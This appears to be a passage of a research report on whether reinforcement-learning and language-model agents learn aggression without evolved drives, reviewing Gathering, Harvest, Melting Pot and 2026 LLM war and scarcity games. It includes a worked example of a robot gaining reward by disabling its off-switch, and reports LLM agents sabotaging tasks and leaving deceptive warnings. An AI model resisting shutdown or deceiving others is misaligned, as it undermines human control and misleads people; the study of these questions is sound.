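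Parochial altruists also became more common when defeated groups lost more members, because the winners' offspring had more places to fill. Under the standard setting of 2.5D, where D is the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, a defeated group loses everyone if D is 40 percentage points or more. Raising the death rate among fighters first increased and then reduced the share of deaths due to war, since very dangerous wars left few fighters alive. Plausible changes in the costs and benefits of altruism made little difference.

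The simulation begins with no fighters, so the first ones arise by mutation. At the standard rate of 0.5%, two or three of the 520 agents get a random type each generation. In the robot experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the rates of mutation and gene mixing a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation accounted for some of the remaining signals.

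Choi and Bowles chose their settings to resemble life among prehistoric foragers, but they warn that there is no evidence that genes for these two traits exist. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war per generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that critics have heavily attacked the assumptions used to match the model to prehistoric life, and that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. Böhm and colleagues tested whether the model could describe attitudes that change within a lifetime or a few generations. They found that people's hostility varied from one outside group to another, whereas an agent in the model is either hostile to all other groups or tolerant of them all.

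## What makes learned aggression subside?

Agents in Gathering attack less when food is plentiful and when a hit removes a rival only briefly. Other experiments keep the food supply fixed and change the penalty for firing, the rewards agents learn from, or which other agents they train with. Some of these changes reduce attacks. Others increase the harvest even though agents keep shooting, or produce peaceful agents that do badly once an attacker joins.

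### Charging for the shot

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two five-player games. Harvest is a version of the commons game, and Cleanup is an early version of Clean Up, the game with the polluted river. In both games, a hit from the beam fines the target 50 points and the shooter 1, but the target stays in play. The shooter therefore gets no time alone with the apples, which was what made tagging worthwhile in Gathering.

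Selfish learners soon mostly stop using a beam like this. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents on similar games, with five agents in each episode. Early in training, the agents fined each other so often that their returns were negative. They quickly learned to stop, but did not learn to preserve the apple patches reliably or to clean the river. However, some agents must still have been firing at the end of training, because selfish groups in Cleanup finished with an average total of −9.9 points and apples only add points.

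The beam in the commons game conserves apples by removing some of the harvesters, but fines don't remove anyone, and selfish agents have little reason to impose them. Making attacks unprofitable can therefore end the fighting without protecting the food supply.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues also changed the reward itself. They adapted a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i learns from

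uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward from the game, N is the number of players, and eᵢ is a running total of the agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The formula compares running totals because two agents seldom eat an apple at the same step. Every agent can see everyone's total.

The α term, nicknamed "envy", lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it. The β term, nicknamed "guilt", lowers the reward when the agent is ahead of others. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

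Envy can make a fine worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. With α = 5 and no guilt term, each of the four loses (5/4) × 8 = 10 points per step to envy. If one of them fines the leader, its own total drops to 1 and the leader's drops to −40. It is now 1 point behind the three others, so it loses (5/4) × 3 = 3.75 points to envy. Including the point it lost by imposing the fine, its total loss on that step is 4.75 instead of 10. A selfish agent would only lose the point.

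The two terms worked in different games:

- In Harvest, envy greatly improved the harvest, and one envious agent among five was enough to keep it sustainable. Guilt helped only slightly.
- In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did well, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to the behavior each game requires. In Harvest, agents must avoid eating too many apples, and they can learn this if they are fined just as they overeat. In Cleanup, agents must clean the river, and a fine received in the orchard doesn't teach them to do that. Guilt does encourage cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the other agents and so narrows the gap in rewards.

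Envious groups in Harvest ate many more apples than selfish groups, but they lost a large part of the benefit to fines. Attacks protected the apples in this game, so envy is a remedy for overharvesting rather than for aggression. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's uncollected apples, purely to reduce that player's lead. They gained no apples by doing so, unlike agents in Gathering, which attack to get food.

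Guilt avoided the losses caused by fines, but it worked only when most of the group had it. A selfish agent can easily exploit guilty agents by eating while they clean.

### Mixing selfish and generous agents

McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. They express the division as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and subtract a penalty in proportion to the distance between this angle and the agent's target. A target of 45° means equal rewards. At 75°, an agent is aiming for the others to get about 3.7 times as much as it does, and at 90° it wants everything to go to them.

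Some populations had the same target throughout. In others, the targets varied around an average. The table gives each population's total return and its equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same:

| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
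| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic groups earned high rewards, but a few agents collected most of them, because some agent has to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them. The mixed groups at 75° shared their rewards more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much.

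It is less clear that the mixture was responsible. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the average target may matter more than the variety. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference in Cleanup, and the gain in Harvest was small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return in Harvest when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

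The study also provides more evidence about cooperation than about attacks. In the two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more, left the last apples uneaten more often and kept further away from others. These measures of work and restraint don't show how often the agents fired.

### When the beam enforces a rule

An agent can use the same beam to take a rival's place at the apples or to punish a rival that breaks a rule. Both count as aggression under this report's definition, but only punishment lets the target avoid the next hit by following the rule.

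Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested whether agents could learn a shared rule from a public record of who had hit whom, and in what situation. Each agent trains a second network on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees another agent doing. The agent receives a small bonus for firing when the network predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it does not. It receives no extra reward for not firing.

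One of their games, Allelopathic Harvest, has berries in three colours. Each colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group plants a single colour. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and turns grey when it eats, so others can see what it has been doing. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

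Groups with the extra network settled on one colour more often and earned more, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. But they fired the beam about as often as ordinary learners, and more often in a second game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from a change in how agents used the beam.

In the berry game, agents disproportionately hit grey agents, which had been eating without planting, and agents that planted the second most common colour. This is harsh on an agent that prefers green in a group that settles on red, because it risks a hit for planting green. Some groups even settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves.

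*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce rules written by the researchers. Eight agents collect plentiful berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and an agent that eats it gets only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. This delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

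In some runs the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it is marked by a change of colour that the others can see. Any agent that is hit loses 35 points. The shooter gains 15 if the target is marked and loses 20 if it is not, so the group loses 20 points when an agent punishes an offender and 55 when it hits an innocent one. Since each poisonous berry takes 3 points from the agent that eats it, a justified punishment makes up for the group's loss only if it stops agents from eating about seven of them. A mistaken hit loses the group as many points as eating about 18.

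An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), tracks attacks during training. Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked players. Hits on marked players then rose as the agents got better at enforcement, and fell as they learned to avoid the taboo berry. Without a taboo, populations never learned to avoid the poison.

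Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, increased punishment at first. Later, agents ate fewer taboo berries than in the runs with one taboo, although there were twice as many to avoid, and punishment also fell to a lower level. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but none with two taboos did. Köster and colleagues argue that the pointless rule gives agents extra practice at enforcement, which carries over to the useful rule. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued that "silly rules" of this kind make groups more robust.

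Here attacks did subside after a violent period of learning. Some of those attacks punished agents for eating the harmless berry, and each hit took 35 points from them. In the 2020 results, the second taboo raised the group's total return only in the middle of training, so its lasting benefits were better avoidance of poison and fewer mistaken hits.

### When an attacker arrives

Agents that have stopped fighting each other may be unprepared for unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of games that test trained agents alongside unfamiliar ones. The agents no longer learn during these tests, so they have to rely on the policies they have already learned.

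In one of the games, Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms. They claim sections of wall, which begin to yield reward after 100 steps. A hit removes an agent for the rest of the episode and cancels its claims. Two shots permanently destroy a section of wall. The agents can all do well by staying in their own rooms, but an agent that breaks through a wall and removes its neighbour can take over the neighbour's room.

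The researchers produced attackers for this game indirectly. They rewarded some agents for extremely aggressive and destructive firing, and trained others alongside them on the game's ordinary reward. In the tests, they used the second group as attackers. These agents still mainly pursued territory, but had become fairly aggressive through training with the first group.

The next table gives the average reward of the agents being tested. A3C, OPRE and V-MPO are learning methods, and "shared" means that agents learned from the group's average reward. The last row is for agents that had trained in the test itself.

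| Agents under test | With their own group | Eight agents, one attacker | One agent, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| A3C, shared | 199 | 160 | 13 |
| OPRE, selfish | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| OPRE, shared | 112 | 71 | 15 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| V-MPO, shared | 233 | 162 | 4 |
| Trained in the test | – | 204 | 273 |

A single attacker reduced most groups' reward by between 20% and 37%. The exception was selfish V-MPO, which had done badly in its own group. Every visitor placed alone among eight attackers lost nearly all its reward. An agent trained in that situation earned more than any group did at peace, so the visitors could have done well but had never learned how. One good strategy was to wait for the attackers to fight each other and then claim the empty rooms.

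Leibo and colleagues designed the test to catch groups that divide the territory fairly but have forgotten how to defend it. Forgetting is plausible because training keeps changing a network's weights after attacks stop, when the network no longer gets practice at handling them. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they had to freeze their punishment-predicting network early in training. Otherwise the group's return rose and then fell, possibly because the network forgot how to judge offences that had become rare. The Territory scores don't distinguish agents that forgot self-defence from agents that never learned it, but testing policies saved earlier in training would.

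Another game shows more clearly that agents trained on shared rewards can do badly among strangers. In Commons Harvest: Open, a 16-player version of the commons game, V-MPO agents trained on shared reward earned 66 each in their own group, compared with 16 for selfish ones. When two of the 16 players were strangers that overharvested and fired their beams often, the shared-reward agents earned 25. With six such strangers they earned 13, less than the selfish agents, whose score stayed at 16. Agents trained with the other two methods showed the same pattern. The strangers' overharvesting may have done as much damage as their firing, but in either case the shared-reward agents had learned a policy that depended on everyone else's restraint.

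### Newer results on the same games

Sharing reward still has the best record in Clean Up. It was the only kind of training that clearly beat random play there in the 2021 tests, and in 2025 Guo and colleagues again found that it did much better than selfish training. These results are about cleaning and harvesting, so they do not show which method best prevents attacks.

The 2026 evidence on attacks is mixed. Gallego's peaceful programs for Gathering were not learned by trial and error, and one of the learners in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* ended up in beam fights. The studies differ in their number of players, penalties and learning methods, so their scores cannot be used to rank envy, guilt, mixed preferences and learned punishment.

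### Is peace written into the reward?

One objection to most of these methods is that designers build in the result they are trying to explain. It is unsurprising that an agent holds back if it loses points for getting ahead. On this view, the experiments show that people can specify peaceful agents, but they provide little evidence about whether selfish agents would ever become less aggressive.

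The objection is right about where the motive comes from, but the motive alone was not enough. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, although the agents still lost points for the same inequalities. The signal had helped because it came soon enough for agents to connect it with what they had just done. A social motive also does not always lead to peace, as the envious agents' fines show.

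Some methods also still work when researchers evaluate agents on the game's original rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues left the bonus for approved punishment out of their returns, and the groups still earned more. Melting Pot scores shared-reward agents on what they collect individually. Baker's agents, trained with randomised social preferences, kept cooperating when each received only its own reward. These evaluations answer the objection that the benefits exist only in the altered reward. They do not show that the agents would stay peaceful, because agents that have stopped learning cannot discover that attacking increases their reward. Researchers could test this by continuing to train the peaceful agents on selfish rewards and counting their attacks.

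Other experiments avoid the problem by leaving the agents selfish throughout. Köster and colleagues' agents care only about their own points, but the designers decide which behaviour is an offence and reward agents for punishing it, so they shape behaviour through the rules of the environment instead of the agents' motives. Weis and colleagues' agents come closer to making peace without help, since they learned to cooperate from their own points alone. However, they did so in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents have no beam to stop using.

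## Does aggression need an evolved drive or human examples?

Most of the agents described so far attack or hold back depending on what brings them reward. This bears on a well-known argument that artificial agents have no reason to fight, because aggression comes from drives that evolution gave to animals. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), and the psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar one.

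### The argument from missing drives

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not supply the goal itself. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even simple nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and reproduce, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, have no such instinct and will serve whatever goals people set, although people may well use them as weapons.

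Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, which shows that intelligent animals need not seek dominance. But males often fight because only the strongest can mate. This suggests that animals fight when they can gain something by it, and an agent that learns from reward can respond to such an incentive without inheriting an instinct.

Critics reply that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to stay in operation, because it can't achieve most goals once someone switches it off. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per step, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points. If it first spends one step disabling the switch, its expected total is 0.99 × 100 = 99 points. Disabling the switch almost doubles its score, even though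 its reward doesn't include survival. In Gathering, removing a rival has the same kind of indirect value.

In *Apocalypse AI*, Shermer quotes a different reason for optimism: a machine that wants anything will also face "punishments from us for behaving badly". This fits the experiments better, since selfish agents mostly stopped firing a beam that penalized them. But it depends on someone imposing the punishment, and nobody did in Gathering.

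### Two theories of human war

Zador and LeCun assume that evolution made people prone to violence. Researchers who study how this might have happened disagree about what evolved.

Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, point out that a war, unlike a fight between two individuals, requires cooperation on each side. They ask why so few animals form coalitions to attack others. A single male elephant seal can keep many rivals away from a group of females, and a few of those rivals could presumably beat him together, but they don't team up. Tooby and Cosmides think the difficulty is mental. Members of a coalition have to notice who is shirking and stop shirkers from sharing the gains, and this gets much harder with more than two members. In their view, neither culture nor general intelligence could provide these skills, so humans and a few other species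 must have evolved specialised mental mechanisms.

They also explain why men might join a war that kills some of them. As an invented example, suppose ten men would father 30 children between them, or 3 each. Two die in a raid, and the eight survivors father the children that the dead men would have had. The survivors average 3.75 children, but the average over all ten is still 3. If victory allows the group to father 10 more children, the average rises to 4, however many of the men die. Selection would therefore favour joining the raid, provided that:

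- victory is nearly certain
- no man knows in advance who will die
- the men divide the gains fairly
- the children do not depend on their fathers' work

A man who knows he will be killed has no such reason to go to war, and Tooby and Cosmides use this to explain why armies panic and flee. They also argue that war is not simply a response to scarcity, because a group can most easily spare its men when food is plentiful.

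The anthropologist Richard Wrangham puts more weight on opportunity. In *Killer species* (2004), he argues that each killing weakens a rival group and so helps the attackers win later contests over territory and food. Selection favours killing when competition is intense and the attackers run little risk. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012) report in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* that chimpanzees have killed members of neighbouring groups only when the attackers were much stronger. Typically, several males caught a lone male or a mother with young, and the attackers' worst injuries were scratches. Evenly matched parties mostly shout, charge and withdraw.

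The two theories differ on whether coalitions need enforcement. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a coalition lasts only if its members reward and punish each other according to each member's risks and contributions. But Wrangham and Glowacki found no evidence that chimpanzees reward those who join an attack or punish those who stay away. Perhaps an attack that carries almost no risk for the attackers needs little enforcement.

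Wrangham and Glowacki also propose that humans evolved to be as cautious as chimpanzees in fights between groups, and that culture explains why some people sacrifice themselves in war. This conflicts with the parochial altruism model, in which a readiness to die for the group evolves. They say nobody knows whether humans have evolved specific adaptations for war, and they cite other researchers who explain war entirely by culture. *From Spears to M-16s* uses the history of the Enga of Papua New Guinea to argue that people in simple societies fight largely to restore a balance of power, so that exchange between groups can continue.

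The evolutionary part of Zador and LeCun's argument is therefore less settled than their article suggests. Wrangham's theory is also as much about conditions as about drives, and his conditions resemble those that led to attacks in Gathering, where food was scarce and an agent lost only a moment of eating when it fired the beam.

### The counterexample

The case against both supposed requirements is short:

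1. The agents in Gathering had no ancestors, no reward for surviving or for harming a rival, and no examples of human behaviour.
2. They learned to attack their rivals when this brought them more apples.
3. If something can happen without a particular cause, that cause is not necessary for it.

It follows that neither an evolved drive nor human examples are necessary for aggressive behaviour.

Someone who sides with Zador and LeCun could fairly say that the reward for apples is itself a drive. The narrower conclusion is that the agents needed some goal, but not one involving dominance, survival or harm. Zador and LeCun expect people to give AI systems goals, so an agent with a harmless-looking goal is the kind of system they have in mind.

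Alternatively, one could call training a form of selection, because it strengthens behaviour that brings reward and weakens the rest. AI systems would then have been through selection, and the original argument would lose its main premise.

A better response is to drop the claim that aggression requires drives and say instead that drives make it more common or more persistent. The experiments do not refute this weaker claim.

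### What one counterexample leaves open

A single clear case can refute the claim that aggression needs an evolved drive or human examples, without showing how likely agents are to learn it. Leibo and colleagues designed Gathering to study conflict, and even there, agents seldom attacked when apples were plentiful. To estimate how common learned attacks are, researchers would need to sample a broad range of worlds. Hughes and colleagues took a similar approach to alliance dilemmas, generating 1,000 games with random payoffs. Researchers could generate worlds with random maps, food supplies and actions, and count how often agents learn to attack. The estimate would still depend on the range of worlds they sampled.

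The experiment also doesn't show whether the behaviour would persist in other settings. A policy from Gathering turns a picture of coloured squares into eight numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to attack anything in a different game. Within Gathering, the behaviour might persist too long. An agent that learned to attack when food was scarce, and then stopped learning, can't discover that attacking no longer helps. Researchers could test this by moving such agents to a map with plentiful apples and counting their hits.

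There is also no evidence of anything like hatred. The network estimates future apples from the agent's current view, which contains no record of who tagged it earlier, so the agent has no basis for a grudge. Giving up some of its own reward just to make another agent worse off would be a behavioural sign of spite. Agents did this in experiments by Hughes and colleagues, but only because the researchers had written envy into the agents' reward.

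### Coalitions are a weaker case

The same argument is harder to make for joint attacks. Learners have shown several of the abilities that a coalition needs, but each time with help that agents in Gathering did not have:

| Ability | Closest result | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting defectors | Baker's agents defected more against a program they had watched defect | Training with randomly shared rewards |
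| Dividing the gains | Bachrach and colleagues' agents mostly got shares close to their bargaining power | An accepted deal ended the game, so nobody could break it |
| Punishing offenders | Köster and colleagues' agents learned to hit agents that broke a taboo | The game marked offenders and paid for hitting them |
| Keeping an outsider from food | In Oasis, one of three agents suffered most of the deaths | Training with randomly shared rewards |

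These results partly fit the view of Tooby and Cosmides that general intelligence is not enough for coalitions. Agents that learned only from their own rewards formed no lasting coalitions in Baker's games. But Baker's other agents, which also had no built-in mechanism for detecting cheats, learned to treat defectors differently once their training included partners with a stake in their success.

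Tooby and Cosmides could reasonably answer that this special training did for the agents what evolution did for humans, but that would mean evolution is only one way to produce such skills. So far there is little evidence that ordinary selfish training can also produce them. These studies also provide no evidence of loyalty in the everyday sense, since none tested whether an agent would stay with a partner that had become a burden.

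### What human text brings with it

Agents built on language models have learned a great deal about conflict before they enter any simulated world, and can start with ideas about enemies, revenge and surprise attacks. An agent in Gathering, by contrast, learns about its rival only through the rival's effect on the supply of apples. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how AI agents behave, describes a study in which language models showed strong hostility to the opposing side in American party politics, as people do.

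Human data can also make agents more peaceful. Developers usually train language models further on human judgements of their answers, which tends to make them cooperative. Human data could therefore increase or reduce aggression overall, and the effect could differ between models.

### War and peace in 320 games

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four commercial models in a simple game about war. In the basic version, two copies of the same model each chose "ATTACK" or "DO_NOTHING" at the same time, and the game ended if either attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes instead of assigning them points. From best to worst, they were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and holding back while the other attacked. This is the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

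Every game lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents did not know how many there would be. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times. The table shows the share of games that ended in war:

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models |
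|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known number of periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

War is more common with three agents partly because there are more agents that could start one. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini stayed at peace in 25% of basic games, as expected if each copy independently held back half the time. At that rate, three copies would all hold back in only 12.5% of games, so war would break out in 87.5% even if no copy became less likely to hold back. The actual figure was 95%. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in about 71% of games, which accounts for roughly a third of the rise from 65% to 81.3%. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

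The three-agent version does not test whether agents form coalitions, because an attack has no particular target. Two agents attacked in the same period in 18 of the 65 wars, but they had no way to plan this or to single out the third.

Telling the agents the number of periods led to war every time, although the actual limit was the same in all versions. Agents often explained their attacks with backward induction, a standard argument from game theory. In the last period, an agent has no future peace to lose, so it does better to attack. Since both agents can foresee this, holding back in the period before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. A Gemini agent said it would use backward induction and then went through the steps.

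Messages reduced the number of wars, particularly those in which both agents attacked. Some agents proposed rules, such as requiring each side to announce an attack one period in advance. The agents could break their word, and 27 of the 34 remaining wars began with only one agent attacking.

All the models faced the same order of outcomes, so the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet must come from differences between the models. Chupilkin warns that the agents' behaviour reflects their training data, design and instructions. Sonnet's 20 peaceful games in the basic version are also inconclusive, because a model that went to war in 10% of games would still have about a 12% chance of keeping the peace in all 20.

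### Scarcity among language-model agents

Chupilkin's game has no food supply. Other 2026 experiments include scarce resources, but two of the most relevant give agents little opportunity or reason to attack.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson had seven agents, each running on a small, older language model, share a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each model read a string of digits showing how many agents had requested the resource in recent rounds, and predicted the next number. A program turned this prediction into the agent's probability of requesting the resource. The agents could only request the resource or hold back, and could not block or remove each other.

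When there was room for only one agent, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that tended to follow their model's prediction made the winning choice 84.2% of the time. Only agents that held back won in an overloaded round, so most of the prediction-followers' wins came from holding back. The "tribes" in this study also came from a rule Johnson added to group agents with similar tendencies. When there was room for two, the rule reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points by splitting the agents into opposing groups of about three, which prevented larger crowds.

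In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents, each running on a different model, used energy for every piece of text they generated and earned it by answering test questions. An agent that ran out of energy shut down unless another agent donated some.

Cutting the number of questions per round from 12 to six had mixed effects. When told to maximise their own energy, the three smaller models still stayed active for all 30 rounds. One larger model lasted 9 rounds on average instead of 14, while the other lasted 7 instead of 5. The agents' stated goal had a clearer effect. Agents never donated in the standard version, where their goals were selfish. When the prompt asked them to maximise the group's energy, the agent that donated most did so on 29% of its turns, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

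In a separate experiment, an agent could use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question, making it worthless for everyone. Only one agent did this, four times in all, and only with the selfish goal. This offers little reassurance, because a selfish agent had little reason to use sabotage. It did nothing to increase the agent's own energy and left fewer questions worth answering. Hansen and colleagues didn't combine sabotage with the shortage of questions, so the study does not test whether scarcity leads to attacks.

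*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents could attack a neighbour to take its energy. Runs began with 20 agents, which could also eat, reproduce, send messages and leave written notes for others. A separate language model read the logs and labelled acts such as aggression, altruism and territorial claims. Antagonistic acts were rare in all versions of the world. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the cooperative tendency that developers train into language models.

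Groups fought most when food was plentiful, contrary to what happened in Gathering. Those agents also remembered 20 steps instead of one, but memory alone cannot explain the difference, because groups with the same memory fought less when food was scarce. The study suggests that abundance freed agents to defend territory instead of cooperating. It also notes that agents with plentiful food had more contact outside their own groups, which probably contributed to the conflict. The result recalls Tooby and Cosmides's point that war need not come from scarcity, though it rests on five runs per version and on labels assigned by a language model.

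Training on human text lets the agents justify attacks and mislead rivals in words. After one agent took energy from another, the victim took energy back and called this self-defence. Another agent left a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its notes that it hoped to keep others away. Agents in Gathering can also return fire, but they have no language. Language models are trained on many people's accounts of being wronged and can write similar ones, so these messages are not evidence that the agents felt wronged.

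### Separating incentives from imitation

We cannot tell from these studies whether language-model agents attack because it benefits them or because people do so in similar situations. In Chupilkin's game, an agent that knew the number of periods would attack whether it worked out the best move or repeated a textbook argument. Loaded wording in the prompts makes the cause even harder to identify. GPT-4o, for example, attacked far less often when Masumori and Ikegami presented their survival test as a game. The agents in *TerraLingua* also received personality traits from human psychology, including one for dominance.

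In Chupilkin's basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. These attacks reflect the models' prior training and the prompt, whereas agents in Gathering learned the effects of tagging a rival over thousands of episodes.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call for test worlds in which researchers can change one possible cause at a time. For aggression, a good design would set incentives and human associations against each other. Researchers could build a foraging world with two unusual actions. One would have the name "attack" but do nothing, while the other, called "action 7", would remove a rival for 25 steps. The agents would have to find out by experience what each action does. When food is scarce, the two explanations predict different behaviour:

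| Agent | Uses "attack" | Uses "action 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows incentives | Rarely, once it learns that nothing happens | Often, once it learns that this brings more food |
| Imitates human conflict | Often | Rarely |

The experiment would also need agents trained from scratch in the same world, to which the names mean nothing. Their use of "action 7" would show what incentives alone can produce. Running both kinds of agent with scarce food and then with plentiful food would show whether they respond to scarcity in the same way.

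A language model that learned to use "action 7" might be drawing on what it had read about the advantages of removing a rival. To test this, researchers could train two small language models on the same amount of text, but remove stories and discussions of conflict from one model's training data. No filter would catch everything, because so much of what people write involves rivalry. Both models would also need to receive the same amount of the usual training in cooperation, or none.

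Researchers should count hits from the first episode and record how much food each victim loses. Differences between the two models at the start would show what the stories of conflict contributed. If the model without those stories began peacefully and then learned to remove rivals only when food was scarce, its attacks would have come mainly from incentives.
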